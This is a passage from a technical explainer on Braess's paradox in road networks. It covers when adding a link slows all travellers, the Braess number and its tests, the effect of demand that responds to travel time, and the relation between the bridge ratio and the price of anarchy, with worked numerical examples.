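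The slope of travel time against demand changes when a path comes into use or empties. When a new path becomes quick enough to use, drivers have another way to adjust to extra demand, so travel time rises more slowly than before. When a path empties, travel time rises faster, because drivers can no longer leave that path to make room for others. In Braess's example, the slope falls from 21 to 2.4 when drivers return to the old paths and rises to 5.5 when the bridge empties.

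Verbree and Cherukuri prove that if the slope of travel time against demand rises at a breakpoint, the paradox occurs throughout the interval just below it. In Braess's example, travel time follows the line 50 + 5.5Q for demands above 8.89. Just below 8.89, travel time rises more slowly than this line and meets it at 8.89, so it must lie above the line's extension. Closing the bridge at those demands brings travel time down to the extended line, so every driver gains. The general proof shows that in any network, removing some set of paths brings travel time down to such an extended line or below it.

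A planner can detect the harm between 3.64 and 8.89 from the rise in slope at 8.89, but not the harm between 2.58 and 3.64, where everyone still takes the zigzag path. To find the harm in that lower range, the planner can extend the last line further, to lower demands, and compare it with the actual travel time. The two cross at 2.58.

A network can have the paradox even if a planner finds no rise in slope. Verbree and Cherukuri change the unit example by letting the bridge take time x and adding a direct road from o to d that takes 2 + x. At a demand of 1, every trip takes 5/3, and closing the bridge would cut this to 1.5. But when the bridge empties at a demand of 2, the slope stays at 1/3, because drivers start using the direct road at the same demand, which offsets the rise in slope that the emptying bridge would otherwise cause.

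The path flows in that network still reveal the paradox, because the zigzag path loses traffic as demand rises from 0.5 to 2. Verbree and Cherukuri prove that the paradox is present whenever an increase in demand must reduce the traffic on at least one path. A planner can check this condition by calculating the equilibrium at a single level of demand, without testing any closures.

Even this check can miss a case. If u and v in the unit example are merged into one node, travel time is 2Q up to a demand of 1 and stays at 2 for higher demands. The slope never rises, and extra traffic can always take link 4 followed by link 2. But banning the turn from link 1 onto link 5 would shorten every trip at demands between 2/3 and 2. A planner who considered only road closures would also miss the problem, because closing a whole road would not help.

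### Why a harmful bridge must help at some lower demand

In both examples, as demand rises, the bridge first shortens trips and then lengthens them. Verbree and Cherukuri show more generally that if a path slows everyone at one level of demand, there must be a range of lower demands at which it makes everyone's trip quicker. Their proof uses the Beckmann function, a sum that is at its minimum when traffic is in equilibrium.

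1. Suppose demand grows by a very small amount, e. If the newcomers take any of the quickest paths, they add e times the current travel time to the function. Other drivers may then switch paths, but since the paths they switch between take equally long, this changes the function by an amount that is negligible compared with e. The minimum of the function therefore grows at a rate equal to the travel time.
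2. At zero demand the minimum is zero. The minimum at a demand of Q is therefore the area under the graph of travel time between 0 and Q.
3. Opening the bridge never raises the minimum. Up to any level of demand, the area under the graph with the bridge open is therefore no larger than the area with the bridge closed.
4. Suppose the bridge adds to travel time at a demand of Q. Travel time changes smoothly enough that the bridge must also do so at demands slightly below Q. If it never saved time at any lower demand, the area with the bridge open would be larger than the area with it closed. Step 3 rules this out, so the bridge must save time somewhere below Q.

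Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of the network, and it works equally well for several new paths at once.

In the unit example, the bridge saves time at demands between 0 and 2/3, where the area between the two graphs is a triangle with base 2/3 and height 1, so its area is 1/3. The bridge adds time between 2/3 and 2, where the triangle has base 4/3 and height 1/2, so its area is also 1/3. In Braess's example, the gain and the loss are both about 51.6. The two must be equal once demand is high enough to leave the bridge empty, because the Beckmann function then has the same minimum with and without the bridge. Equal areas do not mean that the time saved and lost over a day balance, since the losses come at higher demands and affect more drivers.

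The areas also show that the bridge cannot keep slowing trips as demand rises without limit. Above the last breakpoint, both travel times follow straight lines. If the bridge kept slowing trips, the gap between these lines would stay the same or grow, and the accumulated loss would eventually exceed any earlier gain. Verbree and Cherukuri conclude that every network with affine costs and a single origin and destination has a level of demand above which removing paths can no longer shorten trips.

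### Does the paradox disappear at high demand?

Nagurney (2010) had made a stronger claim earlier, in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases*. According to her theorem, if a new path causes the paradox at one level of demand, there is a higher level at which drivers stop using the path altogether. She derived a formula for the increase in demand needed.

In Braess's example, the formula gives a fall of 99/143, or 9/13, in the flow on the bridge for each unit of additional demand. The bridge carries 2 units at a demand of 6, so it empties when demand has grown by 2 × 13/9, or about 2.89, to 8.89, as before. The theorem also covers roads where the delay depends on traffic elsewhere, such as on a crossing street. The Beckmann function cannot always represent such delays, so in this respect the theorem is more general than the argument from areas.

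The theorem also requires that every path carry traffic both before and after the change in demand, and that the link flows determine the path flows uniquely. Verbree and Cherukuri call the assumptions "somewhat restrictive". Braess's example does not meet them at a demand of 3, because the old paths are empty, even though the bridge already does harm. The bridge still empties at a demand of 8.89, so a network can behave as the theorem predicts without satisfying its conditions.

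A more serious difficulty is that a path can empty and later fill up again. Verbree and Cherukuri construct an example by altering the Wheatstone network:

- Links 1 and 5 take 2x, link 2 takes 1 + x, and the bridge takes no time.
- Link 4 has a junction partway along. The stretch before it takes 1 + x and the stretch after it takes x.
- An extra road leads from this junction straight to the destination and takes 5 + x.

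Drivers stop using the bridge at a demand of 3.5. At about 3.89 they begin to use the extra road, which draws traffic away from link 5. As demand grows further, travel time rises more slowly on the zigzag path than on the other paths, and drivers return to it above a demand of 6. The bridge then shortens trips very slightly. A planner who had closed it because it was empty at a demand of 3.7 would have removed a road that drivers would use again at higher demand.

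It is therefore safer to say that the harm disappears at high demand than to say that the path goes out of use. According to the equations, drivers abandon the bridge when links 1 and 5 become so congested that a route using both no longer saves any time. This is a plainer explanation than the "wisdom of crowds" that Nagurney suggests may be at work. Drivers still face congestion, and a trip in Braess's example takes 98.9 minutes when the bridge empties, compared with 92 at a demand of 6. More usefully, Nagurney warns that a city that builds a road for future growth may find that nobody uses it once the growth arrives.

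### Flows that fall as demand rises

Traffic on an individual link can fall as demand rises. In the unit example, the flow on the bridge drops from 1 to 0 as demand doubles from 1 to 2. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023) use the Wheatstone network to illustrate this effect in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. But with one origin and one destination, travel time never falls as demand rises, a result they trace to M. A. Hall in 1978.

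Cominetti and colleagues point out that planning is easier when all link flows rise with demand. Each road then has a demand threshold below which drivers never use it and above which they always do, so a planner can be sure that growth will not empty a road that is busy today. In the Wheatstone network, however, growth in demand can empty the bridge.

Whether rising demand can force a link to lose traffic depends on the layout of the roads. A series-parallel network is one that can be built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. In such a network, the equilibrium at each demand can always be chosen so that no link loses traffic as demand grows. The choice matters only when there are several equilibria. The Wheatstone network is series-parallel only when the bridge is closed, leaving two chains of two links side by side.

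When travellers have different origins and destinations, travel times can even fall as demand grows. Cominetti and colleagues retell an example that Fisk published in 1979. Three towns, a, b and c, lie along a road, and the travel time on each stretch, a–b and b–c, equals the traffic on it. A separate road from a to c takes 90 plus its traffic. One unit of traffic travels from a to b, 100 from b to c, and 20 from a to c, and 3 of those 20 go through b.

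If the traffic from a to b grows from 1 to 4, a–b becomes slower, and one of the 3 units passing through b moves to the separate road. The travel time on b–c then falls from 103 to 102. This benefits 100 units of traffic, so the total travel time falls from 12,444 to 12,384, although 3 more units are on the road. Results for a single origin and destination, including the proof that a harmful path must help at lower demand, therefore need care when a planner applies them to a whole city.

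### When demand responds to travel time

So far, demand has been a number that the planner chooses. In practice, people travel less when trips take longer. They stay at home, take the train or go at another time. A new road that shortens trips usually attracts extra traffic, which transport researchers call induced demand. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, examined the opposite case, in which a new road lengthens trips and so discourages travel.

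Levinson kept Braess's link costs but replaced the fixed demand of 6 with a demand curve. With q units of traffic on the road, the last traveller will accept a trip of up to 180 − 30q minutes. All 6 units would travel only if the trip took no time. Traffic settles at the level where the longest trip the last traveller will accept equals the actual travel time.

With the bridge closed, this happens when 50 + 5.5q = 180 − 30q, which gives a demand of 3.66 and a trip time of 70.14 minutes. With the bridge open, everyone takes the zigzag path, so the condition is 10 + 21q = 180 − 30q. Demand falls to 3.33 and a trip takes 80.00 minutes. The harm is smaller than it would be if nobody could stay at home. If demand were fixed at 3.66, opening the bridge would raise the travel time to about 86.4 minutes. Because about 9 percent of drivers stay at home instead, the remaining drivers' trips are roughly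 6 minutes shorter than that.

Levinson then varied the demand curve. The time that the first traveller would accept ranged from 90 to 270 minutes, and the drop for each further unit of traffic ranged from 15 to 45 minutes. The bridge raised travel time in 97 of the 143 combinations, and demand fell in all 97. Levinson notes that the fall in demand follows logically from the rise in travel time, because the demand curve slopes downwards. The share applies only to the combinations tested and does not indicate how often real roads behave this way.

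The outcome depends on the demand with the bridge closed. If that demand is between 2.58 and 8.89, opening the bridge would make trips longer than the last traveller will accept, so some people stop travelling and the network settles at a higher travel time and a lower demand. If it is below 2.58, trips become shorter and demand grows. Applying this rule to Levinson's grid gives the same count of 97. Levinson reports that demand rises in the other 46 cases, but in four of them the demand is above 8.89 and the bridge stays empty. An exact solution gives no change in those four, so the reported rise presumably comes from rounding in the numerical method.

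A planner can therefore use the range for fixed demand even when travellers respond to congestion, as long as they compare it with demand before the bridge opens. The size of the harm is harder to judge. Nagurney and Nagurney note that in 1994 Hallefjord, Jörnsten and Storøy found it was not obvious what should count as a paradox when demand can change. Total travel time is a poor guide, since it can rise simply because a better road attracts more people.

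One alternative is the surplus, which adds up the difference between the longest trip each traveller would accept and their actual trip. In Levinson's main example, the bridge lengthens each trip by 14 percent and reduces the surplus by about 17 percent. The larger figure includes the loss to people who gave up travelling, whom a survey of drivers on the road would miss.

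## Which link costs allow the paradox

In the unit example and in Braess's, the bridge slows travellers over a wide range of demand, but in other networks of the same shape it never does, however heavy the traffic. Whether the bridge can slow travellers depends on the link costs. When these are affine, a planner can check with a few multiplications.

### What traffic on the bridge adds to every trip

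Suppose that drivers use all three paths once the bridge is open, and that a flow of g crosses it. Compared with the closed network, link 1 gains some traffic, e. Link 4 must lose the same amount, because the total leaving the origin has not changed. At u, a flow of g now turns onto the bridge, so link 2 loses g − e and link 5 gains g − e. The travel times therefore change by

- b1e − b2(g − e) on the upper path,
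- b5(g − e) − b4e on the lower path.

These two paths took equally long before the bridge opened and take equally long afterwards, so the two changes must be equal. This requires e = g(b2 + b5)/S, where S = b1 + b2 + b4 + b5. Putting this value back into either line gives the change in everyone's travel time:

gB/S, where B = b1b5 − b2b4.

Zverovich and Avineri named B the Braess number. In Braess's 1968 example, B = 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 99 and S = 22. The bridge carries 2 units at a demand of 6, so it adds 2 × 99/22 = 9 minutes to each trip, raising the travel time from 83 to 92 minutes.

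S is never negative, so the sign of B determines whether traffic on the bridge helps or harms. Drivers who cross the bridge add traffic to links 1 and 5 and take it off links 2 and 4. B is positive when the product of the slopes of links 1 and 5 is greater than the product of the slopes of links 2 and 4.

The bridge's own costs appear in neither B nor S and affect the result only through g. If B is positive and drivers use all three paths, improving the bridge attracts more traffic to it and makes every trip longer.

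The formula applies only if drivers use both old paths before and after the bridge opens. Zverovich and Avineri prove that if all three paths carry traffic when the bridge is open, both old paths carry traffic when it is closed, so a planner needs to check only the open network. At a demand of 3 in Braess's example, everyone takes the zigzag path when the bridge is open, so the formula does not apply. It would give an increase of 13.5 minutes, but the true increase is 6.5.

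### The balance condition of the electrical bridge

B is zero when b1b5 = b2b4. The same condition, with resistances in place of slopes, means that no current crosses the middle of a Wheatstone circuit. The match is exact when no road has a fixed travel time, and the time taken to reach a junction then corresponds to a voltage drop.

With the bridge closed and no fixed times, the upper path carries (b4 + b5)Q/S and the lower path carries (b1 + b2)Q/S. A driver reaches u after b1(b4 + b5)Q/S and v after b4(b1 + b2)Q/S. Subtracting the second time from the first gives BQ/S, so there are three cases:

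- If B is zero, drivers reach u and v at the same time and gain nothing by crossing.
- If B is positive, drivers reach v first. Someone at u would lose time by crossing to v, so the bridge stays empty.
- If B is negative, drivers reach u first and may gain by crossing. The change in travel time, gB/S, is then negative, so the bridge helps everyone.

Without fixed times, therefore, traffic crosses from u to v only when crossing does no harm. The paradox can occur only if fixed times make crossing attractive even though B is positive.

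Let p = a4 − a1 − a3 and q = a2 − a3 − a5, which are the savings on empty roads from using the bridge instead of link 4 or link 2. If drivers use both old paths while the bridge is closed, the first driver to cross after it opens saves

[q(b1 + b4) + p(b2 + b5)]/S − BQ/S,

before counting any congestion on the bridge itself. The first term is a weighted average of p and q, and does not depend on demand. In Braess's example, p and q are both 40 and B/S is 4.5, so at a demand of 6 the first driver saves 40 − 27 = 13 minutes.

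The ratio B/S appears twice in the analysis. Each further unit of demand reduces the first driver's saving by 4.5 minutes, and each unit of traffic on the bridge adds 4.5 minutes to every trip. Electrical engineers call this symmetry reciprocity. In a network of resistors, if a current sent in at one pair of terminals produces a certain voltage across a second pair, the same current sent in at the second pair produces that voltage across the first.

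### Three conditions for the paradox

The bridge can do harm at some level of demand only if three inequalities hold, and if they all hold, there is always such a level. Moreira and Zverovich take the result from a 2021 book by Zverovich:

- B > 0
- b1q + b2p > 0
- b4q + b5p > 0

The last two inequalities have a simple meaning. When B is positive, the first driver's saving shrinks as demand grows, and it reaches zero at a demand of

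[q(b1 + b4) + p(b2 + b5)]/B.

This is the upper limit of the harmful range. At that demand, the equilibrium flows are (b4q + b5p)/B on the upper path and (b1q + b2p)/B on the lower path. The inequalities therefore require that both old paths carry traffic when the bridge empties. At a slightly lower demand, drivers use all three paths, and since B is positive, the bridge makes their trips take longer.

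We can apply the test, for example, to the unequal network that Zverovich and Avineri studied. Its costs are 2 + 30x on link 1, 36 + 32x on link 2, 6 + 3x on the bridge, 40 + 8x on link 4 and 2 + 19x on link 5.

1. The differences in fixed times are p = 40 − 2 − 6 = 32 and q = 36 − 6 − 2 = 28.
2. The Braess number is B = 30 × 19 − 32 × 8 = 314.
3. The other two conditions give 30 × 28 + 32 × 32 = 1,864 and 8 × 28 + 19 × 32 = 832. All three numbers are positive, so the paradox occurs at some demand.
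4. The upper limit is (28 × 38 + 32 × 51)/314 = 2,696/314, or about 8.59.

At a demand of 5, the first driver to cross the bridge would save 12.7 minutes. About 0.51 units of traffic end up crossing. Since S is 89, this lengthens every trip by 0.51 × 314/89 = 1.8 minutes, from 134.8 to 136.6 minutes.

The lower limit of the harmful range depends on which paths drivers are using when the harm begins. If everyone is still taking the zigzag path, it is

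[q(b4 + b5) + p(b1 + b2)] / [(b1 + b3 + b5)S − (b1 + b2)(b4 + b5)].

In this network that is 2,740/2,954, or about 0.93. Everyone takes the zigzag path until demand reaches 0.97, so the formula applies, and the bridge does harm at every demand between 0.93 and 8.59. If some drivers have already left the zigzag path at the demand the formula gives, the harm begins while drivers are using that path and one of the old ones. Zverovich and Avineri give separate formulas for those cases. For symmetric networks, the limits reduce to the range given earlier.

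#### Roads of one kind

The conditions rule out the paradox when the four old links are roads of the same kind that differ only in length. A road twice as long has twice the fixed time and adds twice as much delay for each extra car, so a_i = cb_i on every old link, with the same c. The second condition then becomes

−cB − a3(b1 + b2) > 0,

which cannot hold if B is positive. Moreira and Zverovich prove a version of this for networks with several classes of road. In their model, each step down the hierarchy, such as from motorway to main road, multiplies the fixed time by one factor and the slope by another. If the two factors are equal, the paradox cannot occur.

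The old links must therefore differ in how their fixed times compare with their slopes. The contrast is clearest in Braess's example and the unit example, where links 1 and 5 are quick when empty but clog easily, as a short street through a town centre might, while links 2 and 4 are slow when empty but take extra traffic well, like a long bypass. Not every link has to fit this pattern, since the paradox still occurs in the unequal network above, where link 2 has the steepest slope of all.

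#### When the conditions hold but the harm is negligible

The paradox can occur even if the bridge is not a shortcut to v on empty roads. Moreira and Zverovich give an example in which link 1 takes 81 + 6,561x, link 2 takes 3 + 9x, the bridge takes 1 + x, link 4 takes 9 + 81x and link 5 takes 1 + x. On empty roads, reaching v over the bridge takes 82 instead of 9, so p is −73, and q is only 1. The three conditions still hold, with values of 5,832, 5,904 and 8.

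At equilibrium, the bridge lengthens trips only when demand is between about 0.954 and 1.014, and at worst it adds about 0.001 to a trip of 92. A planner can use the three inequalities to check whether the paradox can occur, but the bridge may add almost no travel time in a network that barely satisfies them.

### Changing one cost at a time

The unit example shows where the paradox starts and stops as one travel time changes. Links 1 and 5 take time x, links 2 and 4 take time 1, and the bridge takes no time.

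#### The bridge's fixed time

Suppose the bridge takes a fixed time c instead of 0. The harmful range of demand then runs from 2(1 − c)/3 to 2(1 − c). Both limits fall as the bridge gets slower, and at c = 1 the range disappears, because the bridge is no longer a shortcut even on empty roads.

| Fixed time of the bridge | Trip time at demand 0.6 | Trip time at demand 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
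| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| bridge closed | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At a demand of 1, slowing the bridge helps everyone. Drivers at u can use either link 2, which takes 1, or the bridge followed by link 5. If the bridge takes c, they divide between the two routes until link 5 takes 1 − c. By symmetry, link 1 also takes 1 − c, so a trip takes 2 − c. Slowing the bridge therefore shortens every trip by the same amount, until c reaches 0.5 and no one uses the bridge.

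At a demand of 0.6, a bridge that takes no time to cross shortens trips, but a slower one can lengthen them. As the crossing time c rises from 0 to 0.4, every driver still uses the bridge, so every trip lengthens by the same amount. The bridge stops saving time when c reaches 0.1 and does the most harm at 0.4. Above 0.4, drivers begin to leave it, and at 0.7 nobody uses it. Building a slower bridge to save money could therefore turn a useful project into a harmful one.

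Zverovich and Avineri apply their test to an example by the economists Arnott and Small, in which links 1 and 5 take 0.01x, links 2 and 4 take 15 and the bridge takes 7.5. They find that the bridge slows travellers at demands between 500 and 1,500. The example matches the unit example with c = 0.5, scaled so that one unit of time is 15 and one unit of demand is 1,500.

#### The slopes of links 2 and 4

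Let the bridge take no time again, and let links 2 and 4 take 1 + sx instead of 1. B is then 1 − s². At a demand of 1, everyone still takes the zigzag path when the bridge is open, and a trip takes 2 for any s. With the bridge closed, a trip takes 1.5 + s/2. The bridge therefore adds (1 − s)/2 to each trip when s is below 1, makes no difference when s is 1, and saves time when s is above 1.

As s approaches 1, the harm shrinks but spreads over a wider range of demand: from 2/3 to 2 when s is 0, from 0.8 to 4 when s is 0.5, and from about 0.95 to 20 when s is 0.9. The greatest increase in trip time at these values of s falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.05. When s is exactly 1, the bridge carries 1 unit of traffic at every demand above 1, yet trips take as long as they would without it. Zverovich and Avineri call it a pseudo-paradox when a new link makes no difference over a range of demand,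 and think this is more common than the paradox.

The result is different if only one of the two links becomes sensitive to traffic. If link 2 takes 1 + sx and link 4 still takes 1, the product b2b4 is zero, so B stays at 1 however large s becomes. At a demand of 1, the bridge adds 1/(2 + s) to each trip, which is 0.5 when s is 0 and 0.1 when s is 8, but never zero. The upper limit of the harmful range also rises from 2 to 2 + s. A planner therefore could not conclude from heavy congestion on one of the two outer roads that the bridge is harmless.

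#### Congestion on the bridge and on link 1

Congestion on the bridge also reduces the harm without ending it. If the bridge in the original unit example has a travel time of b3x, it adds 1/(2 + 4b3) to each trip at a demand of 1, and the upper limit of the harmful range of demand stays at 2.

*The Prevalence of Paradoxes in Transportation Equilibrium Problems* (1988) shows that if congestion gets much worse along one route, drivers may abandon a different route between the same two places while continuing to use the first. Similarly, in Braess's example with a demand of 6, raising the slope of link 1 from 10 to 24.3 empties the zigzag path but leaves about 1.8 units of traffic on the upper path, even though both paths begin with link 1.

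### Tests for other networks

In 1981, M. Frank proved theorems about the ranges of flow and travel cost in which the paradox occurs in Braess's network. Claude Penchina's 1997 article *Braess' Paradox* reports that the same ranges hold in a simpler version of the network, which extends Frank's theorems to more cases. Penchina's results differ from Frank's only on the effects of congestion on the bridge.

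Taguchi (1982), in *Braess' Paradox in a Two-Terminal Transportation Network*, extended the comparison with electricity to any network with one origin and one destination. In his test, each existing road becomes a resistor whose resistance is the slope of the road's travel time at present traffic, and a current is sent from origin to destination. A new road makes every trip longer if it would carry traffic against the current that would flow between its two ends. In the Wheatstone network, current would flow from v to u when B is positive, so the test gives the same answer as the sign of B.

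Taguchi's own example has costs of 2x on links 1 and 5, 10 + x on links 2 and 4, and x on the bridge, with a demand of 5. B is 3 and S is 6. The bridge carries 3 units of traffic and raises the trip time by 3 × 3/6 = 1.5, from 17.5 to 19. A controller would send 1 unit over the bridge, cutting the total travel time from 87.5 to 85, whereas in Braess's example at a demand of 6 a controller would leave it empty. So a bridge that slows everyone when drivers choose their own routes can still reduce total travel time if a controller assigns the routes.

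The test assumes that the new road would attract drivers and that every link carries traffic both before and after the road opens. It also assumes that either travel times are affine or very little traffic takes the new road.

Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) and Dafermos and Nagurney (1984) later gave formulas for the change in travel time when a new route opens. In *On some traffic equilibrium theory paradoxes*, Dafermos and Nagurney allowed many origins and destinations, and let the travel time on a road depend on traffic on other roads too, as when one stream of cars holds up another at a junction. They kept demand fixed and required travel times to be strongly monotone, which roughly means that a road's own traffic affects its travel time more than traffic elsewhere does.

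Dafermos and Nagurney show that a new path does not slow travellers between the places it joins if a certain test matrix is positive semidefinite, the matrix equivalent of a number not being negative. Milchtaich says that formulas of this kind can in principle reveal the paradox, but finds them "rather complicated". According to *Braess' Paradox*, the entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, the conditions that Dafermos and Nagurney found to be both necessary and sufficient apply only when every route carries traffic. They therefore do not cover Braess's network at a demand of 3, or the unit example at a demand of 1, where the harm is greatest.

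Zverovich and Avineri's analysis covers only the Wheatstone network, with affine costs and one origin and destination, but it applies to any combination of used and unused paths.

### When travel times follow curves

On real roads, travel time usually rises slowly at first and then steeply as the road fills, so both the slope and B depend on the traffic.

The test still works for a small change to a bridge that already carries traffic. In *Braess's Paradox and Power-Law Nonlinearities in Networks*, Calvert and Keady (1993) studied water pipes, where the pressure drop along a pipe corresponds to travel time. Their equations imply that if traffic is crossing from u to v, slightly improving the bridge increases travel time when b1b5 exceeds b2b4, with each slope measured at the present flow.

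When opening a bridge shifts a lot of traffic, the slopes of the cost curves at present flows can mislead. Taguchi showed this by bending the curves in his example while keeping the same equilibrium with the bridge closed. In one version, the resistor test predicts harm, but the bridge cuts trip times from 17.5 to 17. In another, the test predicts no harm, but trip times rise to 19. Taguchi concluded that no test using only the costs at present traffic levels can be generally reliable. A planner also needs to know how each road would perform at the flows after the bridge opens.

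Calvert and Keady prove that the paradox cannot occur in any network where every link takes time c_i x^m, with the same power m throughout and no fixed time. The Beckmann function is then the total travel time divided by m + 1, so the equilibrium is the optimum, as it is for linear costs without fixed times, where the divisor is 2. Penchina's *Power-Law Congestion Costs* (2008) gives a simpler proof and extends the theorem to demand that responds to travel time.

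With different powers on different links, the paradox can occur even without fixed times. Calvert and Keady give a Wheatstone network in which two outer links follow a square law and the other links are linear. In one such case, links 1 and 5 take x², links 2 and 4 take x, and the bridge takes no time. At a demand of 1.44 with the bridge closed, each old path carries 0.72 and takes 0.72² + 0.72, or about 1.24. With the bridge open, links 1 and 5 carry 0.8 each and links 2 and 4 carry 0.64 each. Every link except the bridge then takes 0.64, so every trip takes 1.28, an increase of about 3 percent.

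Links 1 and 5 in this network are quick when lightly used, but their travel times rise more steeply as they fill, much like those of the short roads in Braess's example. With the bridge closed, a driver reaches u after Q²/4 and v after Q/2, so crossing from u to v saves time whenever demand is below 2. The slopes are Q on links 1 and 5 and 1 on links 2 and 4, so B is positive whenever demand is above 1. When demand is between 1 and 2, drivers therefore have reason to cross, but crossing is harmful, even if the bridge can carry very little traffic. When every link follows the same power law, there is no such range of demand, because B changes sign at exactly the point where crossing stops saving time.

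Calvert and Keady also prove a partial converse. Given at least six links that do not all follow the same power law, one can arrange them and choose their capacities so that improving one link makes the whole network worse. Penchina (2009) showed that five links, arranged as a Wheatstone network, are enough if at least one follows a different law from the rest.

The theorem about a common power is useful for water systems, where engineers often assume that the flow in every pipe grows as the 0.54 power of the pressure difference. It is of little use to road planners, because even an empty road takes time to drive along, so travel time is a fixed time plus a term that grows with the flow, which is not a pure power law.

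## How much time the bridge can cost travellers

A planner can tell from the travel times on the links whether a bridge can slow travellers, but also needs to know how large the delay could be. Two ratios help with this, and they are easy to confuse.

- The bridge ratio is the equilibrium travel time with the bridge open divided by the equilibrium travel time with it closed. It is above 1 when the paradox occurs.
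- The price of anarchy is the average travel time at equilibrium divided by the average travel time at the optimum, both with the bridge open. It is never below 1.

The bridge ratio measures how much travellers would gain if the planner closed the bridge, and the price of anarchy measures how much they would gain if a controller assigned every route. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the price of anarchy in 1999 as a general measure of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly.

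The bridge ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy, because a controller could leave the bridge empty and reproduce the traffic pattern of the network with the bridge closed.

The price of anarchy can be high even when closing a road would not shorten any trip. Economists usually illustrate this with a version of Pigou's two-road example. One road always takes 1 unit of time, the other takes a time equal to the traffic on it, and the total traffic is 1. Every driver takes the second road, so each trip takes 1. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 0.75, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Closing either road would leave every trip at 1.

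### The half-demand rule

A planner needs both the optimal and the equilibrium flows to find the price of anarchy. When each link's travel time is an affine function of its flow, one calculation gives both, because the optimal flows at a demand of Q are half the equilibrium flows at a demand of 2Q.

The total travel time is the sum of a_i x_i + b_i x_i² over all links. The equilibrium minimises the Beckmann function, which is the sum of a_i x_i + b_i x_i²/2. If every flow doubles, the Beckmann function becomes the sum of 2a_i x_i + 2b_i x_i², which is twice the total travel time of the original flows. So flows minimise total travel time at a demand of Q exactly when doubling them minimises the Beckmann function at a demand of 2Q.

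The rule can also be explained by the delay each driver causes. A driver on a link carrying traffic x spends a + bx there and delays the others by a total of bx. A controller counts both and gets a + 2bx, which is the time the driver would spend on the link if it carried twice as much traffic.

In Braess's 1968 example, drivers choosing their own routes put 2 units on each path at a demand of 6, so the optimum at a demand of 3 puts 1 unit on each. Drivers on the old paths then take 71 minutes and those on the zigzag path 51, an average of 64.3. With the bridge closed, all drivers would need 66.5 minutes. At this demand, the bridge therefore helps only if a controller assigns the routes, because drivers choosing for themselves would all take the zigzag path and need 73 minutes.

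Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove the rule for any network with affine costs, one origin and one destination. O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016), in *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand*, had already extended it to costs of the form a_i + b_i x^β, with the same power β on every link. The factor of 2 then becomes the β-th root of β + 1, which is about 1.5 for the fourth-power formula that road engineers often use.

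The rule also lets a planner find the average travel time at the optimum from a graph of equilibrium travel time against demand. For a demand of Q, it is the average height of the graph between 0 and 2Q, because the area under the graph up to any demand equals the smallest value of the Beckmann function at that demand.

### Both ratios in the unit example

In the unit example, everyone takes the zigzag path at equilibrium when demand is at most 1. When demand is at most 1/2, everyone also takes that path at the optimum, by the half-demand rule, so the price of anarchy is 1.

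At equilibrium, when demand is between 1 and 2, each old path carries Q − 1 and the zigzag path carries 2 − Q. The optimal flow at demand Q is half the equilibrium flow at demand 2Q, so at demands between 1/2 and 1 the optimum has Q − 1/2 on each old path and 1 − Q on the zigzag path. Links 1 and 5 then carry half a unit each, and the total travel time is 2Q − 1/2. The equilibrium total at these demands is 2Q², so the price of anarchy, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the optimal total, is 4Q²/(4Q − 1).

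Above a demand of 1, no one uses the bridge at the optimum, and a trip takes 1 + Q/2, as in the closed network. The two ratios are therefore both 4/(2 + Q) up to a demand of 2, and both 1 above that.

| Demand | Time, bridge open | Time, bridge closed | Optimum, bridge open | Bridge ratio | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.07 |
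| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.375 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At a demand of 2/3, trips take the same time whether the bridge is open or closed, but they take about 7 percent longer on average than they need to. A controller could achieve the shorter average by sending half of the traffic over the bridge and the rest along the old paths.

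### Both ratios in Braess's example

Braess's network has a bridge ratio of 92/83, or about 1.11, at his demand of 6. The optimum leaves the bridge empty at that demand, so the bridge ratio equals the price of anarchy. Both ratios are higher at lower demand.

| Demand | Minutes, bridge open | Minutes, bridge closed | Optimum, bridge open | Bridge ratio | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
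| 2 | 52 | 61 | 51.7 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 2.58 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 60 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 73 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 3.64 | 86.4 | 70 | 69.4 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 92 | 83 | 83 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 8.89 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both ratios peak at a demand of 3.64, where drivers begin to return to the old paths. The price of anarchy is slightly higher than the other ratio at that point, because a controller would still send about 0.56 units over the bridge. At demands of 4.44 and above, the optimum no longer uses the bridge, and closing it saves drivers as much time as a controller could.

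### Why affine costs cannot add more than a third

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network with affine costs. Their proof builds the optimum in two stages, first for half the demand and then for all of it. With one origin and one destination, we can follow the same argument on a graph of equilibrium travel time against demand. Let T be the equilibrium travel time at demand Q.

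1. The area under the graph from 0 to Q is the Beckmann function at Q, which is the sum of a_i x_i + b_i x_i²/2. This is at least half the total travel time, so the area is at least QT/2.
2. From Q to 2Q, the graph never falls below T, because trips do not get shorter as demand rises. The area there is at least QT.
3. The area from 0 to 2Q is therefore at least 3QT/2, and the average height is at least 3T/4.
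4. The average height is the average travel time at the optimum, so T is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

A network reaches 4/3 only if neither area is larger than this minimum. This requires that the links in use have no fixed time and that travel time stay constant while demand doubles. The unit example meets both conditions at a demand of 1. Everyone uses links 1, 3 and 5, none of which has a fixed time, and a trip takes 2 at every demand from 1 to 2.

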